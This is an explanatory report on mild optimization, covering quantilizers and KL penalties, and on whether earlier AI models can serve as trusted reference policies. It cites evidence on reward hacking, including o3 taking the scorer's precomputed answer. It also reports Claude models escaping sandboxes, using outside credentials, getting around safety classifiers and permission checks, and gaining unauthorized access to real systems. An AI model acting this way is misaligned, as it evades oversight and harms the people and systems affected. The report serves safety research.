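# Earlier AI Models as Trusted Reference Policies for Mild Optimization

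## What does a mild optimizer need from its reference policy?

Mild optimization is a family of AI safety methods for building systems that pursue a goal without pushing it to the extreme. A mild optimizer starts from a reference policy, a way of acting that its designers trust to avoid disaster, and departs from it only within set limits. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action or output in each situation. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every text it could write next. In early work, the intended reference was human behaviour, but developers of language models now routinely use an earlier AI model, often the same system before its last stage of training.

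The methods exist because designers can rarely write down everything they want from a system, so they optimize a proxy, a measurable score that may differ from what people want. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) traces the problem to how people choose proxies. In one of its test cases, a traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars help to regulate a crowd of human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and average speed looks like a reasonable proxy because faster traffic goes with shorter journeys under normal driving. But an optimizer searches for any behaviour that raises average speed, including behaviour no human driver shows. In the simulations, the correlation broke down and commutes ended up worse than under the reference policy.

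This is usually called reward hacking, which the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes as exploiting flaws in a reward signal without fulfilling the real intent of the task. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a boat-racing agent that circled one spot to collect a bonus and never finished the race. Language models exploit tests and graders in similar ways. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives an example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip, but its code searched the running scoring system for the answer already computed there and returned it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes agents that still often hard-code the answers to automated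 tests, though Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports a finding that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less on complex tasks.

An optimizer can exploit a flaw without understanding it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which a revised prompt picked up the vocabulary that an AI judge favoured. The judge's pass rate for the system's stated reasons rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Selecting for high scores is enough to make an error common even if the original policy seldom made it.

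A proxy that overrates every action by the same amount still ranks them correctly, as Wahi points out, so optimizing it harder is harmless. Harder optimization does damage only if the proxy ranks some actions high that people would rank low. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which overoptimizing an imperfect proxy must lower true performance. Mild optimization is for designers who don't know which actions the proxy misranks, since a designer who knew could fix the proxy.

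### The quantilizer and its guarantee

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer in 2015. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, uses the example of a system that must make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A maximizer makes whichever trades score highest, even if they cause a crash. A quantilizer ranks the available actions by the proxy, keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the reference policy's probability, and picks among them at random in proportion to that probability. With q = 0.1, one could approximate this by drawing a thousand proposals from the reference policy, keeping the hundred with the best scores, and choosing one of those at random. At q = 1 the quantilizer is the same as the reference policy, and as q shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximizer over the actions the reference policy might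 take.

The guarantee takes a few lines. Write π₀(a) for the probability that the reference policy takes action a, and Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability. Actions in the top fraction keep their relative weights, and the quantilizer multiplies those weights by 1/q so that they add up to one. Actions below the cut get zero. An action that straddles the cut counts only for the part of its weight that lies above it. So for every action

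Q(a) ≤ π₀(a) / q.

Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, meaning the harm from it that the proxy does not count, and suppose that c(a) is never negative. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (π₀(a) / q) c(a) = (1/q) · E_π₀[c].

The ratio cap is the limit on how many times likelier the new policy may make any action than the reference policy does. A quantilizer's cap is 1/q, so its expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the reference policy's, or ten times for q = 0.1 and a hundred times for q = 0.01. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions carry the cost.

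Taylor also proved that no other rule does better on these terms, a result Carey restates. If a policy makes one action fifty times likelier than the reference policy does, and all of the hidden cost comes from that action, its expected cost is fifty times the reference policy's. If we don't know which actions carry the cost, the only protection is to cap how many times likelier the policy can make any action. A policy gets the highest proxy score under that cap by giving the best-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows and the rest none, which is what a quantilizer does.

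For example, an AI agent might have ten plans for cutting a company's cloud-computing bill. Nine are harmless and save between 1,000 and 9,000 dollars, in steps of 1,000. The tenth deletes the customer backups, which saves 10,000 dollars but causes a loss of 100,000 dollars that the proxy, money saved, leaves out. The reference policy picks each harmless plan with probability 0.111 and the deletion with probability 0.001. With q = 0.2, the top fifth consists of the deletion (0.001), the 9,000-dollar plan (0.111) and most of the 8,000-dollar plan's probability (0.088). The quantilizer picks these plans with five times those probabilities: 0.005, 0.555 and 0.440.

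| Policy | Chance of deletion | Expected saving (dollars) | Expected hidden cost (dollars) | Net (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 5,005 | 100 | 4,905 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 0.5% | 8,565 | 500 | 8,065 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 10,000 | 100,000 | −90,000 |

The quantilizer captures most of the available saving while raising a small risk of deleting the backups fivefold. Whether this is a good trade depends on the reference policy and the size of the loss. If the reference policy picked all ten plans equally often, the top fifth would be the deletion and the 9,000-dollar plan, and the same quantilizer would delete the backups half the time. Its guarantee would still hold, since half is five times the reference policy's one-in-ten chance. With the original reference policy, if losing the backups cost a million dollars, the quantilizer would net 3,565 dollars on average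 against the reference policy's 4,005, so the company would do better not to optimize.

"Action" in these formulas has to mean a complete plan, because the increases in probability multiply when an agent quantilizes separately at each step. With q = 0.2, such an agent can make a given pair of successive actions 25 times as likely as the reference policy does, and a given sequence of ten nearly ten million times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Applying the cap once, to the complete plan, keeps the guarantee but leaves much less room for optimization in any single step.

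### KL-regularized optimization

Developers of language models mostly use a softer limit, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average log-ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the reference policy's, taken over the new policy's actions:

D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / π₀(a)).

It is zero when the two policies agree, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. KL-regularized optimization looks for the policy π that maximizes

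E_π[r] − β · D(π‖π₀),

where r is the proxy and β is the weight of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show what happens without the second term: the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output. With the penalty, the best policy is

π*(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, substitute π* into the objective, which turns into β ln Z − β · D(π‖π*). The first part does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*.

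Like a quantilizer, this policy reweights the reference policy in favour of high scores and cannot take an action to which the reference policy gives zero probability. A large β keeps it near the reference policy, and a β close to zero turns it into a maximizer. A quantilizer multiplies the reference probabilities by 1/q above the cut and by zero below it, so only the ranking of the actions matters. The KL solution instead multiplies them by an exponential of the score, so the size of the score and any error in it affect the result.

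In the cloud-computing example, a KL-regularized policy with a penalty weight of $1,000 has an expected saving of about $8,440, close to the quantilizer's. It has a 1.5% chance of deleting the backups, which is fifteen times the reference policy's chance, compared with five times for the quantilizer. However, its KL divergence from the reference is smaller, at 1.17 nats against the quantilizer's 1.51. If the proxy value of the deletion is raised from $10,000 to $20,000, the quantilizer does not change, but the KL-regularized policy deletes the backups 99.7% of the time.

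A policy can make a rare action far more likely while staying close to the reference policy in KL divergence, because KL divergence is an average. Moving 1% of the probability onto an action that the reference policy takes once in a million makes that action ten thousand times more likely but adds less than 0.1 nats to the divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed (roughly, enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly so), some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence while achieving no more true value than the reference policy. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, a KL penalty prevents this failure. In the paper's tests, the scores of two open reward models looked light-tailed, which suggests that the heavy-tailed case does not describe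 current reward models. However, Kwa et al. doubt that real errors are independent of true value, and they expect that future reward signals could have heavy tails.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue for KL as a safety measure. The penalty is high when the new policy often does what the reference policy almost never does, and an outcome that is impossible under the reference policy stays impossible. The protection is weaker for outcomes that are merely improbable. A limit of one nat lets an event with a probability of one in a million rise to nearly 10%, whereas a ratio cap of five would hold it to five in a million. Cohen and colleagues also advise developers to count the divergence over a whole episode rather than per token (the word fragments that language models produce), for much the same reason that a quantilizer's cap must cover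 the whole plan.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a measure between KL divergence and a cap on the probability ratio. This is the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio itself where KL averages its logarithm. The shift of 1% of probability that had a KL divergence under 0.1 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100. They prove that a penalty of this kind, applied to the situations a policy reaches as well as to its actions, gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and in their experiments it tended to do better than KL. Best-of-n sampling, a common shortcut, caps the ratio automatically. It draws n outputs from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. An output can be returned only if it is among the n draws, so the method never makes any output more than n times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

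### What "trusted" has to mean

A ratio cap limits a mild optimizer's expected hidden loss to a multiple of the reference policy's, so the guarantee is useful only if the reference policy's loss is small. Carey calls a reference policy k-adequate when its average hidden loss is at most k, which limits the quantilizer's hidden loss to k/q. A designer who wants q = 0.01 and will accept a one-in-a-million chance of some disaster therefore needs a reference policy whose own chance of causing it is at most one in a hundred million. The bound assumes that the reference policy meets this standard, and nothing in the quantilizer checks whether it does.

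Carey adds a second condition, which this report has met so far by requiring that c(a) never be negative. Suppose that an action's uncounted effects can be good as well as bad. A reference policy might then have a reassuring average because rare large benefits offset rare large harms, and a quantilizer could discard the benefits and keep the harms. Carey proves that if neither the benefits nor the harms have a limit, only plain imitation of the reference policy retains any guarantee. Anyone estimating the hidden cost therefore has to count the reference policy's harms without subtracting its benefits.

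Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, with recorded human play as the reference. In all three, ordinary optimizers scored well on the proxy but badly on the true goal, and quantilizers did better on the true goal. Quantilizers had mixed results against simple imitation. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on a hill-climbing car and a pinball game. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball. These experiments are small, and they are better evidence that quantilizers avoid the optimizer's failures than that they improve much on the reference.

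Cohen and colleagues need a reference policy that people can trust to avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue, not one trusted in every sense. The agent in the cloud-computing example could start from a reference policy that is slow, unimaginative and often wrong about prices, so long as it almost never deletes backups, because the proxy is there to improve the rest. Calling a policy trusted is a claim about how often it causes a specific kind of harm, and that claim does not extend to other harms. A reference policy that never deletes backups may still leak passwords now and then, and a cap of five allows the optimizer to leak them five times as often.

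People were the natural first candidates for a reference policy. MIRI's announcement suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them, and for many disasters that likelihood is reassuringly low. But people take a long time to write a thousand proposals, and no one can directly compute the probability that a person would have written a given plan. An earlier AI policy avoids both problems. Korbak and colleagues note that a language model allows both sampling and the calculation of likelihoods. It produces proposals quickly, and multiplying its token probabilities gives the exact probability of any text, which a ratio cap or a KL penalty requires. Such models already serve as reference policies. Cohen and colleagues name ChatGPT as the most prominent case of KL regularization, though they call the policy behind its reference only "somewhat" trusted.

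An earlier AI policy may also have a track record, because people may have watched it work over many uses and written down what went wrong. Sampling and exact probabilities make a policy convenient as a reference, but they give no information about its hidden cost. Any reason to believe that cost is small must come from somewhere else, and it is an open question whether the policy's track record can provide one.

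## Which earlier AI policies could serve as the reference, and are older ones safer?

A developer could use three main kinds of earlier AI policy as a reference. The first is a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) policy, a model trained to imitate example answers, usually before any reinforcement learning. The second is a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights from some point in training. The third is a system the public has already used for some time. These kinds overlap, since every released model was once a checkpoint, but people have different reasons for trusting each.

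### The supervised fine-tuned policy

The SFT policy is the usual reference for language models. Developers train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it on example answers to produce the SFT policy. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the model's score on a proxy, while a KL penalty keeps it near the SFT policy. Developers often never release the SFT policy itself, in which case it has no deployment record, meaning a history of real use with known conditions and observed failures.

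Any trust in a model trained to imitate people comes from trust in the people who wrote its examples. If they were careful engineers who never deleted a customer's backups, a model that imitates them well should seldom delete backups either. This reasoning depends on how faithful the imitation is and whether the examples cover the situations that matter. A thousand careful answers to questions about cloud storage are little evidence of what the model will do when it has access to the storage and a command fails.

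It also matters whose behaviour the examples represent. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn considers a language model trained on human writing and prompted to describe how a good person would carry out a task. The model might instead produce the plan of someone who wrongly believes they are good, which would fit the prompt equally well. Choosing who writes the examples reduces this problem, but people don't write all of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists synthetic data generated by other models among the model's training material. If an SFT policy learns from another model's answers, its trustworthiness depends on that model as well.

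### Why developers penalize departures from a fixed reference

The KL penalty began as a way to keep generated text from degenerating. Korbak and colleagues trace it to 2017 work by Jaques and others, under the name "conservative fine-tuning", and to a 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues that established the familiar recipe. People compare pairs of texts, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to score well on the reward model. The penalty measured how far the language model had moved from its state before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT described by Ouyang and colleagues in 2022, used the SFT policy as the reference.

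The penalty is used partly to prevent the policy from collapsing onto the single highest-scoring output. Korbak and colleagues list signs of this collapse in translation, summarization, story generation, dialogue and code, where the text became less fluent and more repetitive. They point out that collapse would be a problem even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because nobody wants a language model that can write only one text. Preventing collapse is therefore a reason to choose a fluent and varied reference policy, but it is unrelated to hidden costs and applies whether or not that policy is safe.

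Another reason for the penalty is to keep the reward model accurate, which was Ouyang and colleagues' stated purpose. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) explains why a reward model depends on the policy whose outputs people compared. The reward model gives each text a single score, and training adjusts the scores until the difference between two of them predicts which text a person will choose. A text's score depends on which other texts it was compared with, much as a chess player's rating depends on their opponents. If reinforcement learning leads the new policy to write texts unlike any in the comparisons, the scores may no longer match what people would choose. Keeping the policy near the reference keeps its outputs similar to the texts that people judged.

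This reason is closer to the purpose of mild optimization because it concerns errors in the proxy. But it requires only that the reference policy resemble the policy whose outputs were compared. If the reference policy sometimes writes dangerous advice and the reward model has learned to give that advice low scores, the reference still serves its purpose. The reward model's accuracy is limited even when the two policies are similar. In the studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, the people who compared texts agreed with one another about 70% of the time and with the researchers between 63% and 77% of the time.

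By 2025, published recipes for training reasoning models differed on whether to keep the KL penalty. DeepSeek kept it when training R1. ByteDance's DAPO recipe dropped it, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length is supposed to move far from its starting point. Mistral also dropped it for Magistral, having found that the policy moved a long way regardless and that holding a second model in memory was not worth the extra compute. These recipes rely heavily on rewards that a program can check, such as the answer to a mathematics problem, so there is often no learned reward model for the policy to exploit. But a checker can still have flaws, like the one OpenAI's o3 exploited.

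None of these developers justified their choice of reference by its safety record. They chose it because training worked better with it, and those that dropped it did so because training worked as well or better without it. They decided how far the new policy could depart from the reference in the same way. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers usually tune this limit by trial and error. The amount of harm a user would tolerate does not directly determine the limit.

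Prinster and colleagues come closer to a reference with a track record. Their method assumes that an agent usually starts from a safe policy, which may be "inherited from a prior deployment", and that experience has shown the policy to be safe. They are not reporting how any language-model developer picks its reference. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does argue from experience, citing earlier Anthropic models as a reason to think severe hidden misalignment unlikely in newer ones. But it uses this argument to assess the newer models, not to choose a reference for training them. Developers that publish little about their training may choose their references for other reasons, but as far as the published recipes show, the trusted reference policy is still a proposal.

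### Earlier checkpoints

An earlier checkpoint might deserve trust because it has had less exposure to the proxy. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit flaws in its tests, and a checkpoint from before that stage has not yet learned those exploits. But it also lacks any caution taught in later stages. If a developer does most of its safety training late, going back to an earlier checkpoint removes most of that training along with the exploits.

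Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, were less safe than the released model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes severe incidents in which it took reckless measures to finish a difficult task. In one, a version leaked information after a tester had asked it to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. All of the severe incidents involved versions from before some of the most effective training interventions. Even those versions were less prone to unwanted actions than Claude Opus 4.6, an older model.

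Checkpoints also tend to be poorly documented. Anthropic saves snapshots throughout training, but the evaluations in the Mythos 5.1 system card are of the final snapshot unless otherwise noted. Some versions are made for special purposes, such as the "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. A developer who wanted to use an intermediate checkpoint as a reference would usually need to test it separately, because neither the final model's results nor the released product's record covers it.

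A checkpoint's failures may take months to find, even when the developer has used it internally. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth only in August, in transcripts that the first search had missed. That case dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. A developer who chose that version as a reference in June would not have known about the incident.

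### Systems that the public has used

A deployed system is the only candidate that people could trust mainly because of its record in real use. With enough users, failures too rare to show up in a few thousand tests become visible. For example, Anthropic's internal monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or very occasionally started helper agents with permission checks disabled. If the true rate were 0.01%, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that used this model as its reference could do such things in up to 1% of completions.

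People use a deployed system that includes more than the model's weights. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If Fable's classifiers block a request, an older model, Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, answers instead, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. A clean record for Fable in these fields would therefore reflect the combined behavior of the model, the classifiers and the older models. A KL penalty or ratio cap computed from the weights alone would rely on a reference policy that the public had never used.

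A model can behave much more safely with protective measures than without them. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on one of Anthropic's sandbox tests, gives results for Mythos 5 under both conditions. Without protective measures, the model misused resources outside the sandbox in 25.8% of scenarios. With clear instructions about the sandbox, a way to report faults, and a check on its commands before they ran, it did so in 0.1%. Someone who saw only the protected system would underestimate the unprotected model's misuse rate by a factor of about 250.

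A developer can deal with this by treating the whole system as the reference policy. For any request that the classifier sends to an older model, the reference probabilities are the older model's. A filter that discards unacceptable outputs can also be handled, because it sets their probability to zero and scales up the others in proportion, as Korbak and colleagues describe. The reference policy then matches the system that produced the record. However, every part of the system has to stay in place, and a reference that includes human reviewers would be slow, which was already a drawback of using people as references.

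### Tests of successive Claude models

Recent tests don't support the general claim that older models behave better. Older systems are still attractive as references because people have had longer to find their faults, but a long record can show either that a system is safe or that it is dangerous.

The clearest evidence against the idea that older models are safer comes from Siren, a test described in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026). Anthropic gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and leaves something outside that would help with the task. The test covers 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, and the models run without the safeguards of the released products. In the weakened-sandbox results that Pogorelec cites, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. The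 rates for two newer models were much lower, at 3.3% for Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, released in November.

A stricter count, covering only the use of outside resources without reasonable authorization, ranks the models in the same order. According to 杨, the rate was 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. Anthropic has not fully established the cause of the decline, but it suspects that supervised examples, and reinforcement learning tasks that teach models to respect boundaries, contributed.

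These rates come from scenarios designed to tempt the models, so they are not estimates of how often misuse happens in ordinary work. But they show how much the choice of reference could matter for this kind of harm. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that used Mythos 5 as its reference would have no meaningful guarantee in these scenarios, because ten times 25.8% is more than 100%. With one of the newest models as its reference, it would misuse outside resources in at most 16% of scenarios, which is still a poor guarantee.

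The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar improvement. In its original test, Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and some safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. When AISI investigated further in October 2026, newer Claude models attacked less often. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they more often suspect they are being tested.

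Other comparisons favour the older model. Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, scored slightly worse than Opus 5, from July, on Anthropic's automated audit for misaligned behaviour. The newer model was more willing to cooperate with misuse and to accept claims of authorization that it could not verify. It was also less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, more often following instructions to say something false when it judged the harm to be low. But it was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task.

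Although Opus 5.5 was among the models that did so well in the sandbox test, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it refused users' malicious agentic requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic evaluated. In longer conversations, it handled the topic of biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but tracking and surveillance worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, which belongs to a smaller line of models, rates the alignment risk as very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models.

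| Newer model | Compared with | Measure | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | Mythos 5 | Using credentials or files from outside a sandbox | Newer |
| Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Automated audit for misaligned behaviour | Newer |
| Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5 | Automated audit for misaligned behaviour | Older, slightly |
| Opus 5.5 | Other models in the same evaluation | Refusing malicious requests as an agent | Older |
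| Sonnet 5 | Earlier Sonnet models | Overall alignment risk | Older |

All of these models come from one company, and most were released within a few months of each other. The sample is too narrow to establish a general rule about whether older or newer models are safer, but it is enough to refute the claim that an older model is reliably safer. It also shows why a developer has to choose the reference for a particular harm. Opus 5.5 would be a much better reference than Mythos 5 for an agent that might leave its sandbox. For an agent that strangers can instruct, the developer would want to look first at the refusal results, where Opus 5.5 does badly.

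### Models that are unable to do harm

A model can have a low rate of harm because it is unable to cause harm or because it is disposed not to. A test that counted only misuse outside the sandbox would give good scores both to a weak model that never finds a way out and to a stronger model that gets out but misuses nothing there.

Siren partly separates inability from disposition, because it also measures how often a model accesses, or tries to access, something outside. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models did so in 21% to 32% of scenarios but misused it in at most 1.6%, so no more than about one in thirteen of these episodes ended in misuse. When the models did gain access, inability cannot explain most of that restraint. It looks more like a disposition, unless the models held back because they suspected a test.

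Overall risk ratings combine ability and disposition. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model to date and the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to a skilled mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a novice does because clients hire the skilled guide for harder climbs. Sonnet 5's higher risk rating might similarly reflect greater ability rather than worse intentions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 separately reports that the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed, and that it shows no new concerning alignment properties.

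The quantilizer's guarantee doesn't depend on this distinction, only on how likely the reference policy is to cause the harm. But the reason the harm is unlikely affects how long it stays unlikely. Someone may give the old model better tools, a more detailed manual, or a helper agent that can do what it cannot. A model that was safe only because it didn't know how to reach the backups may delete them once the new tools make that easy. A model disposed to leave backups alone is more likely to keep doing so, although new circumstances can change dispositions too.

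KL-regularized training has a related weakness, because it can make rare actions far more likely while adding little to the divergence. If an old model rarely produces a dangerous plan only because it rarely gets all the steps right, training that teaches it the steps may make the plan more likely while the penalty stays modest. A ratio cap on the complete plan would prevent this, but it would also prevent the model from learning a useful plan that was just as rare.

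### What an old reference costs

A quantilizer can improve on its reference policy only by selecting among that policy's outputs, and only by a limited amount. The cap of 1/q limits its KL divergence from the reference policy to log₂(1/q) bits, where each bit of selection halves the set of candidates. Finding one output in the top fraction q takes about 1/q samples on average, so each further bit doubles the number of samples needed. It also doubles the limit on hidden harm.

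The table applies this to a 10,000-token plan at $40 per million output tokens, Anthropic's standard price for Fable 5.2. An older model may cost less per token, but the total cost would grow in the same way.

| q | Bits of selection | Samples per plan | Cost per plan (dollars) | Limit on hidden cost, relative to the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 10 | 4 | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 100 | 40 | 100 times |
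| 0.001 | 10.0 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 times |
| 0.000001 | 19.9 | 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 times |

The value of a few bits of selection depends on the task. If an old model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, and a perfect checker recognizes correct solutions, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, it needs almost 700,000 for a 50% chance. A newer model may solve the same problem in one attempt. Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Fable 5 on agentic coding benchmarks at roughly half the cost per task, so a developer who stays with the older model pays more even without sampling extra attempts to select from.

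Jermyn uses this arithmetic to argue that quantilizing adds little to the underlying model. A single sample from a model of good human behaviour is about as safe and as capable as a random good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world or solve quantum chemistry, because both are improbable under the reference policy. Drawing more samples and keeping the best makes useful feats more likely, but also moves the result away from the behaviour people had reason to trust. The selected output might imitate an exceptionally able biologist whose invention has terrible side effects, or a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous to the extent that it is more powerful, and that a developer would gain more ability by training a bigger model for longer.

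A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't start from a generative model (one that imitates a body of data, as a language model imitates text), not to make generative models themselves safer. They are meant for cases where the imitated behaviour is safe and the task needs only light selection. The commenter thought the risk of unsafe training data mattered more than the trade-off between selection and safety, and that training a second model on the selected outputs might avoid the extra computation.

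The reply is right about what quantilizers are for, as the comparison with a maximizer in the cloud-computing example showed. Training a second model would also reduce the sampling needed for each use. With q = 0.01, collecting 100,000 selected examples takes about ten million samples, but after that each use takes only one. The trade-off would remain, however. A perfect copy of the quantilizer has the same few bits of selection and the same hundredfold limit on hidden cost, and an imperfect copy may not keep that limit.

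Another participant suggested feeding a model's outputs back into its training, so that its standard for a pretty good biologist rises over time. Newer policies would then replace the reference from time to time. The gradual change did not much reassure Jermyn, because a smooth path could still lead from an average human to a very dangerous model.

Jermyn's argument is strongest against old references, because a ratio cap applies to good outcomes as well as bad ones. Suppose the reference policy solves a task with probability s and causes a disaster with probability k. A quantilizer can solve the task with probability at most s/q, so it needs a q no larger than s to make success nearly certain. The upper bound on its chance of disaster, k/q, is then at least k/s. The safety of a reference policy for a given task therefore depends on its rate of disaster relative to its rate of success.

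In the following made-up comparison, a newer model is a hundred times more likely than an older one to cause a disaster on any single attempt:

| Reference policy | Chance of success (s) | Chance of disaster (k) | q needed | Samples | Limit on chance of disaster (k/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Newer model | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 in 50,000 |

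The newer model gives a guarantee five times stronger and needs one five-hundredth as many samples. An older model that is safe only because it is weak tends to have both a low chance of disaster, k, and a low chance of success, s, so its safety disappears once a quantilizer has selected hard enough to make it useful. An older model is the better reference when it already succeeds at the task fairly often, or when its chance of disaster is lower than the newer model's by a larger factor than its chance of success is. To know whether that holds, a developer needs a good estimate of k. If the disaster has never happened, the only direct evidence from use is the number of times the model has worked without one.

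## How long a failure-free record does the guarantee require?

A clean record can't prove that a failure rate is zero. A system that fails once in a million uses will almost certainly get through its first thousand without failing, just like a system that never fails. But the longer a clean record is, the less likely it would be if the failure rate were high, so we can use its length to calculate an upper limit on that rate.

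### The rule of three

Suppose that a policy fails with the same probability p on every use, and that the uses are independent, so one outcome tells us nothing about the next. The chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible after a clean run, statisticians commonly set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

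p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, after n clean uses we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 3/n. The 95% means that if the true rate were higher, a record this long would be clean less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Drug regulators require the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. After a trial of 300 patients, the rule gives an upper limit of 1% on the side effect's rate, even if the drug never causes it. The rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is, because a short record has too little evidence to support a lower limit.

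A quantilizer can multiply the reference policy's failure rate by up to 1/q, so its own limit after n clean uses of the reference policy is

3/(qn).

A more intuitive derivation of this formula starts from the fact that a quantilizer behaves the way the reference policy does when it picks an action from its top fraction q. In a record of n uses, that happened about qn times. The other uses show only that the reference policy is safe when it picks actions the quantilizer would discard. Applying the rule of three to the qn relevant uses gives 3/(qn).

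In the earlier example, limiting the chance of disaster to one in a million with q = 0.01 required a reference policy whose own chance of disaster is at most one in a hundred million. To support that claim at 95% confidence, the developer needs 300 million uses without a disaster, about three million of which fall in the top 1%.

| q | Clean uses for a limit of 1 in 10,000 | For 1 in a million | For 1 in 100 million |
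|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60,000 | 6 million | 600 million |
| 0.1 | 300,000 | 30 million | 3 billion |
| 0.01 | 3 million | 300 million | 30 billion |
| 0.001 | 30 million | 3 billion | 300 billion |

A one-in-a-million risk per use adds up when the quantilizer runs many times. After N uses, the expected number of disasters can be as high as 3N/(qn), which reaches one when N is qn/3. With q = 0.01, a record of 300 million clean uses therefore supports about a million uses of the quantilizer before this upper limit reaches one expected disaster.

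The developer could also test the quantilizer itself in a sandbox. This needs only three million clean runs for the same limit, because every run falls in the relevant region. But each quantilized plan needs about 100 samples from the reference policy, so the total is again 300 million samples, which would cost about $120 million at the earlier price of 40 cents per 10,000-token plan. Testing the quantilizer directly still saves money, because the developer has to execute and check only three million plans instead of 300 million. For long agent tasks, executing and checking plans may be most of the expense.

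### Short chats and long agent tasks

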